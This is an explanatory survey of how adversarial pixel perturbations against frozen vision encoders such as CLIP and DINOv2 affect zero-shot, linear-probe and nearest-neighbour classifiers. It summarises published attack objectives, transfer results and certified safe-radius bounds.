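# How adversarial perturbations of a vision foundation model's features affect zero-shot, linear-probe and nearest-neighbour classification

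## How a frozen image encoder becomes a classifier, and what an adversarial perturbation is

A vision foundation model is a large neural network, trained once on millions of images, that other people reuse for their own tasks. To classify images, the user leaves the network unchanged and adds a small rule that turns its output into a class label. An adversarial perturbation is a change to the image, usually too faint for a person to notice, that an attacker computes to make the label wrong. Many applications share the same few published networks, so one weakness can affect all of them. *Dithering Defense* (Belousov, Pulfer and colleagues, 2026) calls the shared network "a single point of failure".

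### The encoder and its features

An image encoder is a network that turns an image into a vector of fixed length. This vector is the image's feature, which many papers call an embedding or a representation. The feature is far shorter than the image itself. A colour photograph of 224 × 224 pixels, a common input size, consists of 150,528 numbers, one each for red, green and blue at every pixel. *Task-Agnostic Attacks Against Vision Foundation Models* (Pulfer, Belousov and colleagues, 2025) covers 18 encoders, whose features range from 384 numbers for the smallest encoder to 1,536 for the largest.

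Most of these encoders are vision transformers, which cut the image into square patches, typically 14 or 16 pixels wide, and turn each patch into a vector called a token. Each layer then updates every token using information from all the others. An extra token, the class token, belongs to no patch and gathers information from the whole image. Its final value often serves as the feature.

A good encoder gives similar features to images with similar content, so the geometry of the features is useful even though no single number in a feature has an agreed meaning. Cosine similarity is the usual measure of how similar two features are. It is defined as cos(a, b) = a·b / (‖a‖ ‖b‖), which is 1 when the vectors point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. It ignores length, so doubling a feature doesn't change its cosine similarity to any other feature.

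OpenAI's CLIP learned this geometry from captions. Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, trained an image encoder and a text encoder together on 400 million image-text pairs collected from the internet. A linear projection after each encoder maps its output into a shared space. Each training step computes the cosine between every image and every text in a batch of N pairs, then adjusts both encoders to raise the cosines of the N true pairs and lower those of the N² − N others. With N = 32,768, each image has to match its own caption better than 32,767 wrong ones. After training, an image's features lie near those of text that describes what it shows.

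Meta's DINOv2 was trained on images alone, without text. Its method builds on DINO, which *Emerging Properties in Self-Supervised Vision Transformers* (Caron, Touvron and colleagues, 2021) introduced as "self-distillation with no labels". Two copies of the network, a student and a teacher, receive different crops of the same photograph. The teacher's weights are a running average of the student's earlier weights. Each copy produces scores, which a softmax function turns into probabilities, and training changes the student so that its probabilities p_s approach the teacher's p_t (the loss is −Σ p_t log p_s). This pushes the two copies towards the same scores for a small crop of a dog's ear and a large crop of the whole dog, so the features come to encode what the crops have in common. *DINOv2* (Oquab, Darcet and colleagues, 2023) scaled this up to 142 million images and added a loss for patches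 hidden from the student and a term that spreads the features of a batch apart.

### Three heads

An image encoder f maps an image x to a feature z = f(x). Classifying the image also requires a head, which is any method that turns a feature into a label. In all three cases below, the encoder is frozen, meaning its weights stay fixed.

Zero-shot classification needs only the names of the classes. The user writes a prompt tⱼ for each class j, such as "a photo of a cat", passes it through the text encoder g, and picks the class whose prompt feature has the highest cosine with the image feature. Schlarmann, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *Robust CLIP*, write the rule in this form:

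label = argmaxⱼ cos(f(x), g(tⱼ))

Here f includes CLIP's projection into the shared space. The wording of the prompt affects accuracy. Radford and colleagues gained 1.3 percentage points on ImageNet, the standard benchmark with 1,000 classes, by writing "A photo of a {label}." instead of the bare class name. Averaging the features of 80 prompts per class added another 3.5 points.

A linear probe learns its classes from labelled images. The user computes their features once and trains a matrix W and a vector b, with one row wⱼ and one entry bⱼ per class, so that the right class gets the highest score:

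label = argmaxⱼ (wⱼ·z + bⱼ), the position of the largest entry of Wz + b

Zero-shot classification is a special case of a linear classifier in which the rows of W are the prompt features, scaled to length one, and b is zero, as Radford and colleagues point out. The zero-shot head therefore has nearly the same form as the linear probe, but its weights come from language instead of labelled images.

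Nearest-neighbour classification (kNN) trains nothing. The user stores the features zᵢ of labelled images with their labels yᵢ, finds the k stored features closest to z, and lets them vote:

label = argmaxⱼ (number of the k nearest zᵢ with yᵢ = j)

Caron and colleagues found that k = 20 worked best in most of their runs, while *Two Global Crops Suffice* (2026) uses k = 10. Many evaluations weight the votes. On ImageNet, *A Mixed Diet Makes DINO An Omnivorous Vision Encoder* (2026) weights each neighbour in proportion to exp(cos(z, zᵢ)/0.07), so a neighbour whose cosine is higher by 0.07 counts about 2.7 times as much. Nearest-neighbour classification needs no training, but it requires storing the features of every training image. With features of 1,024 numbers, ImageNet's 1.28 million training images require storing 1.3 billion numbers, compared with roughly one million for a linear probe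 on the same task.

The choice of head changes accuracy on clean images by several points. The linear-probe and nearest-neighbour figures in the table are ImageNet accuracies that Oquab and colleagues measured on CLIP and DINOv2 encoders of the same size class (ViT-L/14). The zero-shot figure comes from *Robustness of Vision Foundation Models to Common Perturbations* (2026).

| Head | What the user supplies | CLIP | DINOv2 |
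|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot | class names, plus a text encoder that matches the image encoder | 68.4% | unavailable as released |
| Linear probe | labelled images, to train W and b | 84.3% | 86.3% |
| kNN | labelled images, to store as features | 79.8% | 83.5% |

The zero-shot entry is somewhat low. Radford and colleagues reached 76.2% using a version of the same encoder that takes larger images and averaging over their 80 prompts.

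An encoder's accuracy can also vary widely across the three heads. MAE, an encoder trained to fill in missing parts of images, scores 76.6% with a linear probe and 49.4% with kNN in the same comparison by Oquab and colleagues. Its features evidently contain class information in directions that a trained W can pick out, but the distances between features reflect that information less well. A given movement of the feature may therefore not reduce the accuracy of all three heads equally.

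The DINOv2 column has a gap because DINOv2 came without a text encoder. CLIP's text encoder cannot be substituted, because the cosine similarity between an image feature and a text feature is meaningful only if training has placed both in the same space, and the two models' feature spaces are not aligned. Any zero-shot result for DINOv2 therefore depends on added parts and further training. In *DINOv2 Meets Text*, Jose, Moutakanni and colleagues (2024) kept DINOv2 frozen, added two trainable transformer blocks on top, and trained a text encoder from scratch to match the resulting features. This system, dino.txt, reaches 81.6% zero-shot accuracy on ImageNet according to *DINOv3* (2025), which reports 82.3% for the same recipe applied to DINOv2's successor.

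### Small changes and the budget that limits them

Computers commonly store each colour value of a pixel as a whole number from 0 to 255. The standard way to limit an attacker is to cap how far any one of these values may move. With x for the original image and δ for the perturbation, the cap is

‖δ‖∞ = the largest |δᵢ| over all colour values i ≤ ε

and ε is the perturbation budget. After rescaling to the range from 0 to 1, one storage step equals 1/255, which is why papers write budgets in 255ths. At ε = 8/255 an orange pixel with the values (200, 120, 40) may become anything from (192, 112, 32) to (208, 128, 48). That is about 3% of the full range, and the attacker may use it on all 150,528 values at once. An image x + δ is adversarial if it stays within the budget, remains a valid image, and receives a wrong label.

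Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, used a dot product to explain why such a faint change can matter. Suppose a score is w·x, with n pixel values and weights of average absolute value m. An attacker who moves every pixel value by ε in the direction of its weight's sign raises the score by εmn. This effect grows with n, even though no value moves by more than ε. Random noise of the same strength mostly cancels out. If all weights have the same absolute value, its typical effect is only εm√n, which is about 388 times smaller for a 224 × 224 colour image.

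Near a given image, a deep encoder seems to behave enough like a dot product for small computed changes to alter its output. Goodfellow and colleagues changed the label that GoogLeNet, an image classifier of the time, gave to a photograph by shifting each pixel value by about the smallest step the image format can store. Foundation models also withstand random noise much better than computed perturbations. In *Adversarial Attacks on Foundational Vision Models* (Inkawhich, McDonald and Luley, 2023), uniform random noise at 16/255 had very little effect on CLIP encoders, but computed perturbations of the same size defeated them.

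### Projected gradient descent

Finding a good δ is an optimisation problem, and the usual tool for it is projected gradient descent (PGD), which Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, made the standard test. The attacker first picks a quantity L to increase, for instance the classifier's error on the correct label. Then:

1. Start from the image, usually with a little random noise inside the budget.
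2. Compute the gradient of L with respect to every pixel value, which gives the direction in which each value should move to increase L.
3. Move every value by a fixed small step α in that direction.
4. Clip any value that has left the budget or the valid range back to the nearest allowed value, and return to step 2.

One round is xₜ₊₁ = Π[xₜ + α · sign(∇L(xₜ))], where Π stands for the clipping. *Benchmarking Robust Self-Supervised Learning Across Diverse Downstream Tasks* (Kowalczuk, Dubiński and colleagues, 2024) uses a budget of 8/255, a step of 2/255 and 20 rounds, which are typical settings. Without clipping, 20 such steps could move a value by 40/255, well over the budget.

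PGD is not guaranteed to find the worst perturbation, so accuracy measured under PGD is an upper limit on accuracy under the strongest possible attack. Mądry and colleagues restarted PGD from 100,000 random points around each of several images and found that the runs ended at different perturbations with very similar values of L. This suggests that a single run usually gets close to the highest possible L, though their networks were small classifiers of digits and tiny photographs, and they did not rule out isolated, stronger perturbations.

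### What the attacker knows, and what the attacker aims at

Computing the gradients in step 2 requires the network's weights. In a white-box attack, the attacker has the target encoder's weights and computes the gradients on it directly. In a black-box attack, the attacker does not have them, and one common approach is to compute the perturbation on a different encoder, the surrogate, and rely on it also working on the target. White-box access is often realistic for foundation models. Inkawhich and colleagues note that few organisations can train such models and that most users download them from the same public platforms, where download counts show which ones are popular. An attacker can therefore guess which encoder the target uses, and Inkawhich and colleagues use "white-box" to mean that the guess was correct.

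Knowledge of the head is a separate matter, and papers differ on whether "white-box" includes it. Belousov and colleagues assume an attacker who has both encoder and head, whereas the attacker in Inkawhich and colleagues' work has at most the encoder. The difference decides what L can be. With h for the head, y for the correct label and d for some measure of distance between features, there are two choices:

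- head attack: maximise the error of h(f(x + δ)) on the label y
- feature attack: maximise d(f(x + δ), f(x))

Pulfer and colleagues call head attacks task-specific and feature attacks task-agnostic. A head attack runs the gradient back through one head and its encoder, so it pushes the feature wherever that head is weakest. Even a small budget can greatly reduce accuracy. Using PGD at 3/255 on the smallest DINOv2 encoder with a classification head, Belousov and colleagues cut accuracy on the Pascal VOC photographs from 94.89% to zero. A feature attack needs no head, class names or labels. It drives the feature away from its starting point, and the same image can then be tried on any head.

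An attack is less effective when the attacker doesn't know the head, though often only slightly. Kowalczuk and colleagues ran both attacks at 8/255 against linear probes on two sizes of DINOv2 and three datasets. The head attack reduced accuracy to 0% in all six cases. The feature attack reduced it to between 0% and 6% in five cases and to 20% in the sixth, which was the larger encoder on STL10.

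Both attacks work through the same steps. The attacker changes the pixels from x to x + δ, which shifts the encoder's output by the feature displacement Δ = f(x + δ) − f(x). The head then assigns a label to z + Δ. The attacker changes only the test image, so the prompt features, the matrix W and the stored neighbours stay as they were before the attack. The size of Δ that the attacker can produce within the budget depends on the encoder, while the size needed to change the label depends on the head and its margin, which is the winning class's lead over its nearest rival.

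## How an attack moves the features without knowing the classifier

In a feature attack, the attacker computes the clean image's feature z₀ = f(x) and keeps it as a fixed reference. Each round of PGD then changes the pixels so that the new feature z = f(x + δ) lies further from z₀. Published attacks differ mainly in how they measure the distance between z and z₀.

### Cosine, centred cosine and Euclidean distance

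Inkawhich and colleagues measure the angle between the two features. Their attack, which they call "Away From Start", solves

minimise cos(f(x + δ), f(x)) over all δ with ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε

The cosine starts at 1 and can in principle fall to −1, where the perturbed feature points in the opposite direction.

A plain cosine can hide large changes if all of an encoder's features share a common part. Averaging the features of many images gives the mean feature μ, and for some encoders μ lies far from the origin. Each feature is then μ plus a smaller part v that is specific to the image. Suppose μ has length 10 and v has length 3, at right angles to μ. Reversing v completely, from μ + v to μ − v, only lowers the cosine to (100 − 9)/(100 + 9), or about 0.83. Pulfer and colleagues therefore subtract the mean first:

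minimise cos(f(x + δ) − μ, f(x) − μ)

In the example, this centred cosine falls all the way from 1 to −1.

Centring made less difference in practice than the example suggests. Pulfer and colleagues ran the attack with and without centring on four encoders with linear heads, using Imagenette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet. For the ViT-B DINOv2 encoder, accuracy fell from 90.5% to 0.4% without centring and to 0.2% with it. (The standard vision transformer sizes run from ViT-S, the smallest here, through B, L and H to G.) The gap was largest for MAE, whose accuracy fell to 9.2% without centring and 6.2% with it. Centring probably matters little because PGD uses only the sign of each gradient entry, so an objective that changes slowly still produces full-sized steps.

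Kowalczuk and colleagues use Euclidean distance instead:

maximise ‖f(x + δ) − f(x)‖₂

Centring does not change the Euclidean distance, because μ cancels in the subtraction. The distance does depend on the feature's length, so an attacker who maximises it may use part of the perturbation budget to lengthen or shorten the feature, which does not affect zero-shot predictions.

Hu, Gu and colleagues (2024) found in *As Firm As Their Foundations* that direction is the better target on CLIP. They computed perturbations at 8/255 on a CLIP encoder and fed the images to segmentation models built on CLIP, which assign a class to every pixel. Segmentation is usually scored by mean intersection over union (mIoU), the overlap between predicted and true regions, where 100 is perfect. One model, SAN, scored 54.1 on clean images. Maximising the Euclidean distance between features lowered the score to 34.3,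 and minimising the cosine similarity separately for every token lowered it to 6.1.

The two objectives use different distance measures, and only the cosine version treats each patch separately. To test whether this second difference mattered, Hu and colleagues computed a single cosine over all the tokens joined together. This did less damage than the patch-by-patch version but more than Euclidean distance. On encoders with the same architecture trained to classify images rather than match them to captions, the advantage of the patch-by-patch cosine attack shrank from 23% to about 11%. CLIP's training compares only directions, which may be why direction carries more of the meaning in its features.

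### Getting away from the clean image

All of these objectives have an awkward starting point. The gradient of the cosine with respect to the perturbed feature is

∇cos(z, z₀) = z₀ / (‖z‖ ‖z₀‖) − cos(z, z₀) · z / ‖z‖²

At the clean image, z equals z₀ and the cosine is at its maximum of 1. The two terms of its gradient with respect to z both equal z₀/‖z₀‖² and cancel. The gradient with respect to the pixels is therefore also zero, because it is the gradient with respect to z multiplied by the encoder's derivatives. Centring does not help, because the two centred features also coincide. Squared Euclidean distance has the gradient 2(z − z₀), which is also zero, and plain Euclidean distance has no defined gradient there. A head attack rarely has this problem, because a clean image is seldom exactly at a minimum of the classification error.

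The flat region is tiny. For a small displacement Δ,

cos(z₀ + Δ, z₀) ≈ 1 − ‖Δ⊥‖² / (2‖z₀‖²)

where Δ⊥ is the part of Δ at right angles to z₀. The slope therefore grows in proportion to the displacement, and almost any nudge is enough to get the optimisation going. Kowalczuk and colleagues supply the nudge with PGD's usual random start, using uniform noise between −ε and ε.

Random image transformations have the same effect. In each round, Inkawhich and colleagues resize the image with probability one half to a random size between 170 and 224 pixels, and Hu and colleagues rescale it by a random factor between 0.75 and 1.25. The encoder gives the resized image a slightly different feature, so z differs from z₀ even when δ is still zero, as long as z₀ comes from the original image. Both groups resized images to make their perturbations work on other encoders, so escaping the flat point is a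 by-product.

The algorithm in Pulfer and colleagues' paper starts at the clean image and lists no noise or transformations, so in exact arithmetic it would never move away from that image. Their results show that it does move, probably because of rounding errors. The two terms do not cancel perfectly on a computer, and PGD's usual sign step turns even a tiny remainder into a full-sized step.

### Pulling a feature towards a chosen image

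An attacker who wants a particular label can choose an image xₜ with that label and pull the feature towards it:

maximise cos(f(x + δ), f(xₜ))

The gradient is not zero at the start, because the two images have different features. If xₜ is a photograph of a dog and the attack succeeds, the perturbed feature lies close to that photograph's feature. A head that labels the photograph "dog" will probably label the perturbed image "dog" too, whether it uses prompts, a linear layer or stored neighbours. The untargeted forms don't let the attacker steer the image towards a chosen label, but they can succeed in more ways, because the feature can move in any direction away from z₀.

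Pulfer and colleagues define a targeted form but test only the untargeted one. Inkawhich and colleagues test a related attack on CLIP whose target is the feature of a text prompt rather than of an image:

maximise cos(f(x + δ), g(t)) − λ cos(f(x + δ), f(x)), with λ = 0.25

Here x is an image of random noise and t is a prompt such as "this is a photo of a" followed by a class name. The attacker needs a text encoder and the name of one class, but no photograph of that class. The second term is the away-from-start objective, which Inkawhich and colleagues kept because it helps the perturbation transfer to other encoders.

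### Results on DINOv2 and CLIP

The attack of Pulfer and colleagues has four steps:

1. Run a set of training images through the encoder and average their features to obtain μ.
2. Compute the clean image's centred feature and hold it fixed.
3. For 50 rounds, change the pixels to lower the centred cosine, keeping every value within 8/255 of the original.
4. Round the result to whole pixel values, save it as a PNG file, and reload the file for testing.

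The last step ensures that the attack works as a real image file, which cannot store fractional changes.

They also fix image quality at a peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR) of 40 decibels (dB). PSNR is 10 log₁₀(255²/MSE), where MSE is the mean squared change per colour value. At 40 dB, the root-mean-square change is 1% of the full range, or about 2.5 steps on the 0–255 scale. A perturbation that moved every value by the full 8/255 would have a PSNR of only about 30 dB, so the quality target is the stricter limit. Because every attack has the same PSNR target, feature attacks and head attacks can be compared at equal distortion.

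The attacker can try to move the encoder's class token, its patch tokens or both. Pulfer and colleagues compared these options on two DINOv2 encoders. They trained one head for classification and another for segmentation on Pascal VOC, with the encoders frozen. The table gives accuracy for classification and mIoU for segmentation, both in per cent.

| Attack at 40 dB | ViT-S classification | ViT-S segmentation | ViT-B classification | ViT-B segmentation |
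|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 96.3 | 81.4 | 97.0 | 80.8 |
| Feature attack, class token | 7.9 | 19.2 | 11.8 | 23.5 |
| Feature attack, patch tokens | 0.1 | 11.6 | 0.0 | 7.5 |
| Feature attack, both | 2.0 | 13.3 | 2.1 | 11.8 |
| Head attack on classification | 0.0 | 19.8 | 0.0 | 14.1 |
| Head attack on segmentation | 40.6 | 9.2 | 43.9 | 8.9 |

Moving the patch tokens damaged classification as much as attacking the classifier directly. Attacking the segmentation head did much less damage, leaving classification accuracy at 40.6% on ViT-S and 43.9% on ViT-B. An attacker who does not know the victim's task would therefore do better to attack the features than to guess and attack the wrong head.

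Ordinary image edits affect the same system far less. The ViT-S classifier kept 95.9% accuracy after a horizontal flip, 94.5% after blurring and 88.5% after a 90° rotation. It fails under attack because of the direction of the change rather than its size, since a rotation alters the pixel values far more than the attack does.

Surprisingly, moving the patch tokens hurts classification more than moving the class token, which summarises the image. Pulfer and colleagues measured both attacks on ViT-S. Attacking the class token reduced the cosine between its clean and perturbed values to −0.8, an angle of about 143°, and accuracy in that run fell to 7.5%. Attacking the patch tokens reduced the class token's cosine only to −0.3, but accuracy fell to 0.1%. The classifier may also have read the patch tokens, which could explain why the attack that turned the class token less caused more errors.

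The attack's effect also depends on the depth at which the attacker measures the displacement, but it does not change steadily with depth. When Pulfer and colleagues targeted the class token in the third of the encoder's 12 layers, accuracy fell to 27.1%. Targeting the sixth layer left it at 91.1%, and targeting the eleventh reduced it to 6.2%. They do not explain why attacks on the middle layers are weak.

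CLIP's zero-shot classifier also failed when Pulfer and colleagues attacked only the image encoder. On ImageNetV2, a newer set of photographs for ImageNet's 1,000 classes, accuracy fell from 55.95% to 0.03%, below the 0.1% expected from random guessing. The correct class was among the five highest-scoring classes for 83.39% of clean images and 0.21% of attacked ones, compared with 0.5% for random guessing. The attack evidently pushes features away from the correct prompt rather than just scrambling them.

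Image retrieval resembles nearest-neighbour classification, since it ranks stored images by how similar their features are to the query's. Pulfer and colleagues tested retrieval on photographs of Oxford buildings and scored the rankings by mean average precision (mAP), which reaches 100 when all the correct images come first. On the easy queries, the attack reduced DINOv2's score from 82.1 to 0.6 for ViT-S and from 87.9 to 1.0 for ViT-L. The score for the largest encoder, ViT-G, fell slightly less, from 85.2 to 7.4.

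These perturbations can lose most of their effect if someone edits the image after the attack. Belousov and colleagues ran a cosine feature attack on the same retrieval task at 3/255 and reduced the ViT-S encoder's mAP from 84.46 to 0.46. Flipping the attacked image horizontally before encoding it restored the score to 82.02. An attacker can prepare for such edits with the Structure Invariant Attack (SIA), which makes several copies of the image in each round, transforms blocks of each copy at random, and averages the gradients. After SIA, the same flip restored the score only to 4.02.

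### Transfer to other encoders and to fine-tuned ones

In all the results so far, the attacker has the victim's encoder. Pulfer and colleagues also tried perturbations from each of their 18 encoders on all the others. The table shows Imagenette accuracy, in per cent, for the four sizes of DINOv2.

| Encoder used for the attack | Tested on ViT-S | Tested on ViT-B | Tested on ViT-L | Tested on ViT-G |
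|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-S | 0.4 | 82.6 | 90.5 | 91.9 |
| ViT-B | 75.3 | 0.2 | 81.4 | 84.9 |
| ViT-L | 79.0 | 70.9 | 1.0 | 68.2 |
| ViT-G | 73.7 | 57.1 | 39.3 | 1.5 |

An attack that reduces accuracy to nearly zero on the encoder it was computed on often lowers it only slightly on another size of the same model. Perturbations from the larger encoders transfer better than those from the smallest. Transfer is usually even weaker between encoders trained with different methods. Perturbations computed on DINO ViT-B lowered the accuracy of DINOv2 ViT-B only from 90.5% on clean images to 88.0%, but they lowered that of MSN ViT-B, another encoder trained without labels, from 85.8% to 66.0%.

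When the attacker has the right encoder, the feature attack works on all 18 encoders, though unevenly. It left 0.2% accuracy on DINOv2 ViT-B but 25.2% on the ViT-H version of I-JEPA, an encoder that learns by predicting the features of missing image regions. Head attacks left between 3.1% and 6.0% on every encoder. On all four DINOv2 sizes, the feature attack reduced accuracy more than the head attack did. An attacker who knows the head could always submit the feature attacker's image, so the head attacks in this comparison must have been weaker than the strongest possible ones.

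Transfer is weak partly because the attack uses plain PGD. Pulfer and colleagues raised the distortion to 32 dB, a root-mean-square change of about 2.5% of the range, and attacked from iBOT ViT-B, another self-supervised encoder. With plain PGD, the extra distortion barely lowered accuracy on DINOv2 ViT-B, from 86.6% at 40 dB to 85.5% at 32 dB. With SIA, which optimises the perturbation over randomly transformed copies of the image, accuracy at 32 dB fell to 39.2%.

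Attacks also transfer more easily when the victim's model is built on an encoder from the same family as the attacker's. Hu and colleagues computed perturbations on CLIP's ViT-B encoder by combining random resizing with an attack on every layer. The perturbations reduced the score of SAN, a segmentation model built on CLIP's larger ViT-L encoder, from 57.7 to 14.4.

Many users adapt a public encoder to their own task, which changes the network the attacker has to fool. Full fine-tuning updates all the weights. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) keeps the original weights and trains small additions to some of them, here in the attention layers. Pulfer and colleagues adapted three encoders to ImageNet both ways, then attacked them with perturbations computed on the original encoders. The table gives Imagenette accuracy under the feature attack, in per cent.

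| Encoder | Not fine-tuned | LoRA | Full fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2 | 0.2 | 10.4 | 92.4 |
| MAE | 6.2 | 15.6 | 87.3 |
| MSN | 9.9 | 14.0 | 84.5 |

LoRA gives almost no protection, while full fine-tuning removes most of the attack's effect. Head attacks computed on the original models showed the same pattern, leaving DINOv2 at 5.0% after LoRA and 92.0% after full fine-tuning. Full fine-tuning protects only against attackers who lack the new weights, because anyone who obtains the fine-tuned encoder can run the attack on it directly.

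### One perturbation for every image

The attacks above compute a new perturbation for each image. A universal perturbation is a single δ that the attacker computes once and can then add to any image without computing more gradients. *Downstream-agnostic Adversarial Examples* (Zhou, Hu and colleagues, 2023) introduced AdvEncoder, an early version for pretrained encoders.

Instead of optimising δ directly, they train a small generator network G that turns one fixed noise input into the perturbation. The loss they minimise has three parts:

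L = L_adv + 5 L_hfc + L_q

- L_adv compares the attacked image's feature with the clean features of a batch. It falls when the feature becomes less similar to that of its own clean image and more similar to those of other images.
- L_hfc is minus the distance between the high-frequency parts of the clean and attacked images. Minimising it changes fine texture, on which image classifiers rely heavily.
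- L_q is the size of the change to the image, which keeps the perturbation faint.

The texture term addresses a general difficulty with feature attacks. Zhou and colleagues point out that an attack may move a feature a long way without moving it out of its class's region. Without labels, the attacker cannot tell whether this has happened.

The tests covered 14 training methods, including DINO, all on ResNet-18, a convolutional network much smaller than today's foundation models. The attacker had the encoder but neither its training data nor the user's data, and built the perturbation from a separate collection of images. At a perturbation size of 10/255, a single perturbation succeeded on about 74% of images on average for the encoders trained on ImageNet, with individual encoders averaging between 67% and 83%. A visible patch covering 3% of the image succeeded on about 93%. In retrieval,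 the perturbation reduced a DINO encoder's mAP on STL10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, from 79.6 to 23.0.

Zhou and colleagues report that their attack still works well after full fine-tuning, unlike the per-image attack of Pulfer and colleagues. The two experiments differ in too many ways to show which result is typical. Zhou and colleagues used a larger perturbation budget and a small network fine-tuned on little data, whereas Pulfer and colleagues fine-tuned large transformers on ImageNet. A perturbation shared across images may also rely on weaknesses that fine-tuning changes less, though neither experiment tests this.

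### Disrupting attention as well as the feature

A transformer's tokens exchange information according to an attention matrix, whose entry A(r, c) gives the weight that token r places on token c. Silva, Becattini and Seidenari (2025), in *Attacking Attention of Foundation Models Disrupts Downstream Tasks*, attack this matrix together with the feature. They record the clean image's attention in the last layer and minimise its overlap with the perturbed image's attention:

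L_atn = sum over attention heads of the average of A_clean(r, c) · A_adv(r, c) over all pairs of patches

The attention heads in this formula are parallel copies of the attention mechanism inside the encoder and are not part of the classifier. The overlap is large if the same pairs of patches have high attention weights in both images. The weights in each row add up to 1, so lowering them for the patches that mattered raises them for others, and the tokens then draw more information from less relevant parts of the image.

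A separate term pushes the feature away from its clean value. The paper describes this term both as a dot product to minimise and as a Euclidean distance, which an attacker would have to maximise, though the aim is the same. Silva and colleagues rescale this term and the other one in each of 250 rounds so that they count equally.

For classification, attacking attention as well as the feature adds little. At only 2/255, Silva and colleagues changed a ViT-B/16 classifier's label for 97.9% of ImageNetV2 images by attacking the feature alone, 86.4% by attacking attention alone, and 98.4% by attacking both. PGD with access to the labels reached 99.9%. At 8/255, CLIP's zero-shot accuracy on 1,000 ImageNet images fell to 0.1% with the feature term, 1.0% with the attention term and 0% with both.

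The ranking reverses on tasks that depend on where things are in the image, where the attention term does more damage. On DINOv2 ViT-S, the feature term lowered the segmentation score from 42 to 2.6, while the attention term lowered it to 0.8. The feature term directly attacks the summary of the whole image that a classifier needs, but segmentation depends more on how patches relate to each other.

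Attacking attention did not solve the transfer problem. Silva and colleagues computed perturbations on CLIP's ViT-B/16 encoder and tested them on a CLIP model with a convolutional encoder, where the task was to find the right caption for a photograph. The combined attack succeeded on 6.4% of images, compared with 6.6% for the feature term alone.

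## How far a feature must move before each classifier errs

An attack changes a label only if the feature displacement Δ moves the feature across a boundary between two classes. The distance from the clean feature to the nearest boundary is a safe radius, because no shorter displacement can change the label. The three heads place their boundaries differently, so one image can have three different safe radii. A user can compute these radii, or at least lower bounds on them, from the clean feature and the head, without running an attack.

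### Linear probes

Suppose a linear probe gives the clean feature z the label y. Its score for class j is sⱼ = wⱼ·z + bⱼ, and the lead of y over a rival j is s_y − sⱼ. After the attack, that lead becomes

(s_y − sⱼ) + (w_y − wⱼ)·Δ

By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the dot product can lower the lead by at most ‖w_y − wⱼ‖ ‖Δ‖. The lead over every rival therefore stays positive if

‖Δ‖ < min over j ≠ y of (s_y − sⱼ) / ‖w_y − wⱼ‖

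Nern, Georgi and colleagues (2022) proved this as Theorem 2 in *On Transfer of Adversarial Robustness from Pretraining to Downstream Tasks*, for heads without the bias terms bⱼ. Mousavi, Sherafat and colleagues (2026) use the same condition with biases for speech encoders in *Transferable Adversarial Robustness for Speech Foundation Models via Hierarchical Stabilization*.

The nearest decision boundary may be with a class other than the runner-up. Suppose class y scores 4 points above the second-place class and 6 above the third, and its weight vector differs from theirs by vectors of length 1 and 3, respectively. Dividing each score gap by the corresponding length gives boundary distances of 4 and 2, so the safe radius is 2, determined by the third-place class.

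The radius is exact in feature space. The features that receive label y form a region with one flat side for each rival class that borders it, and Mousavi and colleagues point out that the formula gives the distance from z to the edge of that region. With two classes, the formula reduces to |w·z + b| / ‖w‖, where w and b are the differences between the two classes' weights and biases. *Getting a-Round Guarantees* (2022) lists this radius as sound and complete in exact arithmetic, meaning that no shorter displacement changes the label and no larger radius would be safe.

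Multiplying W and b by ten leaves the radius unchanged, because every lead and every ‖w_y − wⱼ‖ becomes ten times larger. Multiplying the features by ten and dividing W by ten makes the radius ten times larger, but the classifier is no more robust, because every displacement also becomes ten times longer. Radii from different encoders, or from heads that use differently scaled features, are therefore not directly comparable.

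### Why a longer displacement may change nothing

The condition is sufficient but not necessary, because a displacement longer than the radius may run parallel to the nearest boundary or away from it. The attacker is also limited to values of Δ that a pixel change within the budget can produce.

Mousavi and colleagues found that direction matters, because the longest displacement was not the most harmful. They attacked a speech encoder that they had trained to resist attack, limiting the perturbation to about 3% of the recording's strength. One attack maximised the displacement. The other lowered the distance in the formula above, which is the probe's lead divided by the weight difference. On the task of recognising what a speaker wants, accuracy was 84.6% under the first attack and 68.3% under the second. The first attack also did less damage on the other three tasks.

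A classifier can still err after a short displacement if its margins have shrunk too. One variant of the training cut displacement by 93% compared with the original encoder, but it lowered clean accuracy by 20.8 percentage points and raised robust accuracy by only 13.5. The full version cut displacement by 82% and raised robust accuracy by 43.8 points. An encoder can reduce displacement by making all its features more alike, but this also brings the boundaries closer. The full version guards against this by keeping clean features near their original values.

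Widening the margin can improve robust accuracy even when the encoder stays the same. In a second stage, Mousavi and colleagues retrained only the linear head, using clean recordings and a loss term that rewards distance from the boundary. Averaged over three encoders and four tasks, this raised robust accuracy by 4.0 points and lowered clean accuracy by 1.1 points. The first stage, which trained the encoder, had added 46.4 points of robust accuracy.

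Nern and colleagues tested the condition on images. They used two convolutional encoders that other researchers had trained to resist attack, one on CIFAR-100's small photographs and one on ImageNet. They fitted linear probes to these encoders for three new tasks: CIFAR-10 (small photographs in ten classes), Fashion-MNIST (greyscale pictures of clothing) and Intel Image (photographs of landscapes and buildings). For each test image, they ran one PGD attack to maximise the displacement and another to change the label. The budget was 8/255 for the CIFAR-100 encoder and 1/255 for the ImageNet encoder.

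| Encoder | Task | Average displacement | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy | Images that meet the condition |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-10 | 0.98 | 70.9% | 42.2% | 13.4% |
| CIFAR-100 | Fashion-MNIST | 2.11 | 84% | 56.2% | 10.1% |
| CIFAR-100 | Intel Image | 1.05 | 78.5% | 56.8% | 26.3% |
| ImageNet | CIFAR-10 | 15.7 | 92% | 16% | 0.1% |
| ImageNet | Fashion-MNIST | 53.2 | 87% | 0% | 0% |
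| ImageNet | Intel Image | 2.75 | 91.2% | 85.3% | 56.2% |

Every image that met the condition kept its label under attack, but so did many images that didn't meet it. On CIFAR-10 with the CIFAR-100 encoder, 42.2% of images kept their label and only 13.4% met the condition, so it identified fewer than a third of the images that withstood the attack. It identified the largest share, about two thirds, on Intel Image with the ImageNet encoder.

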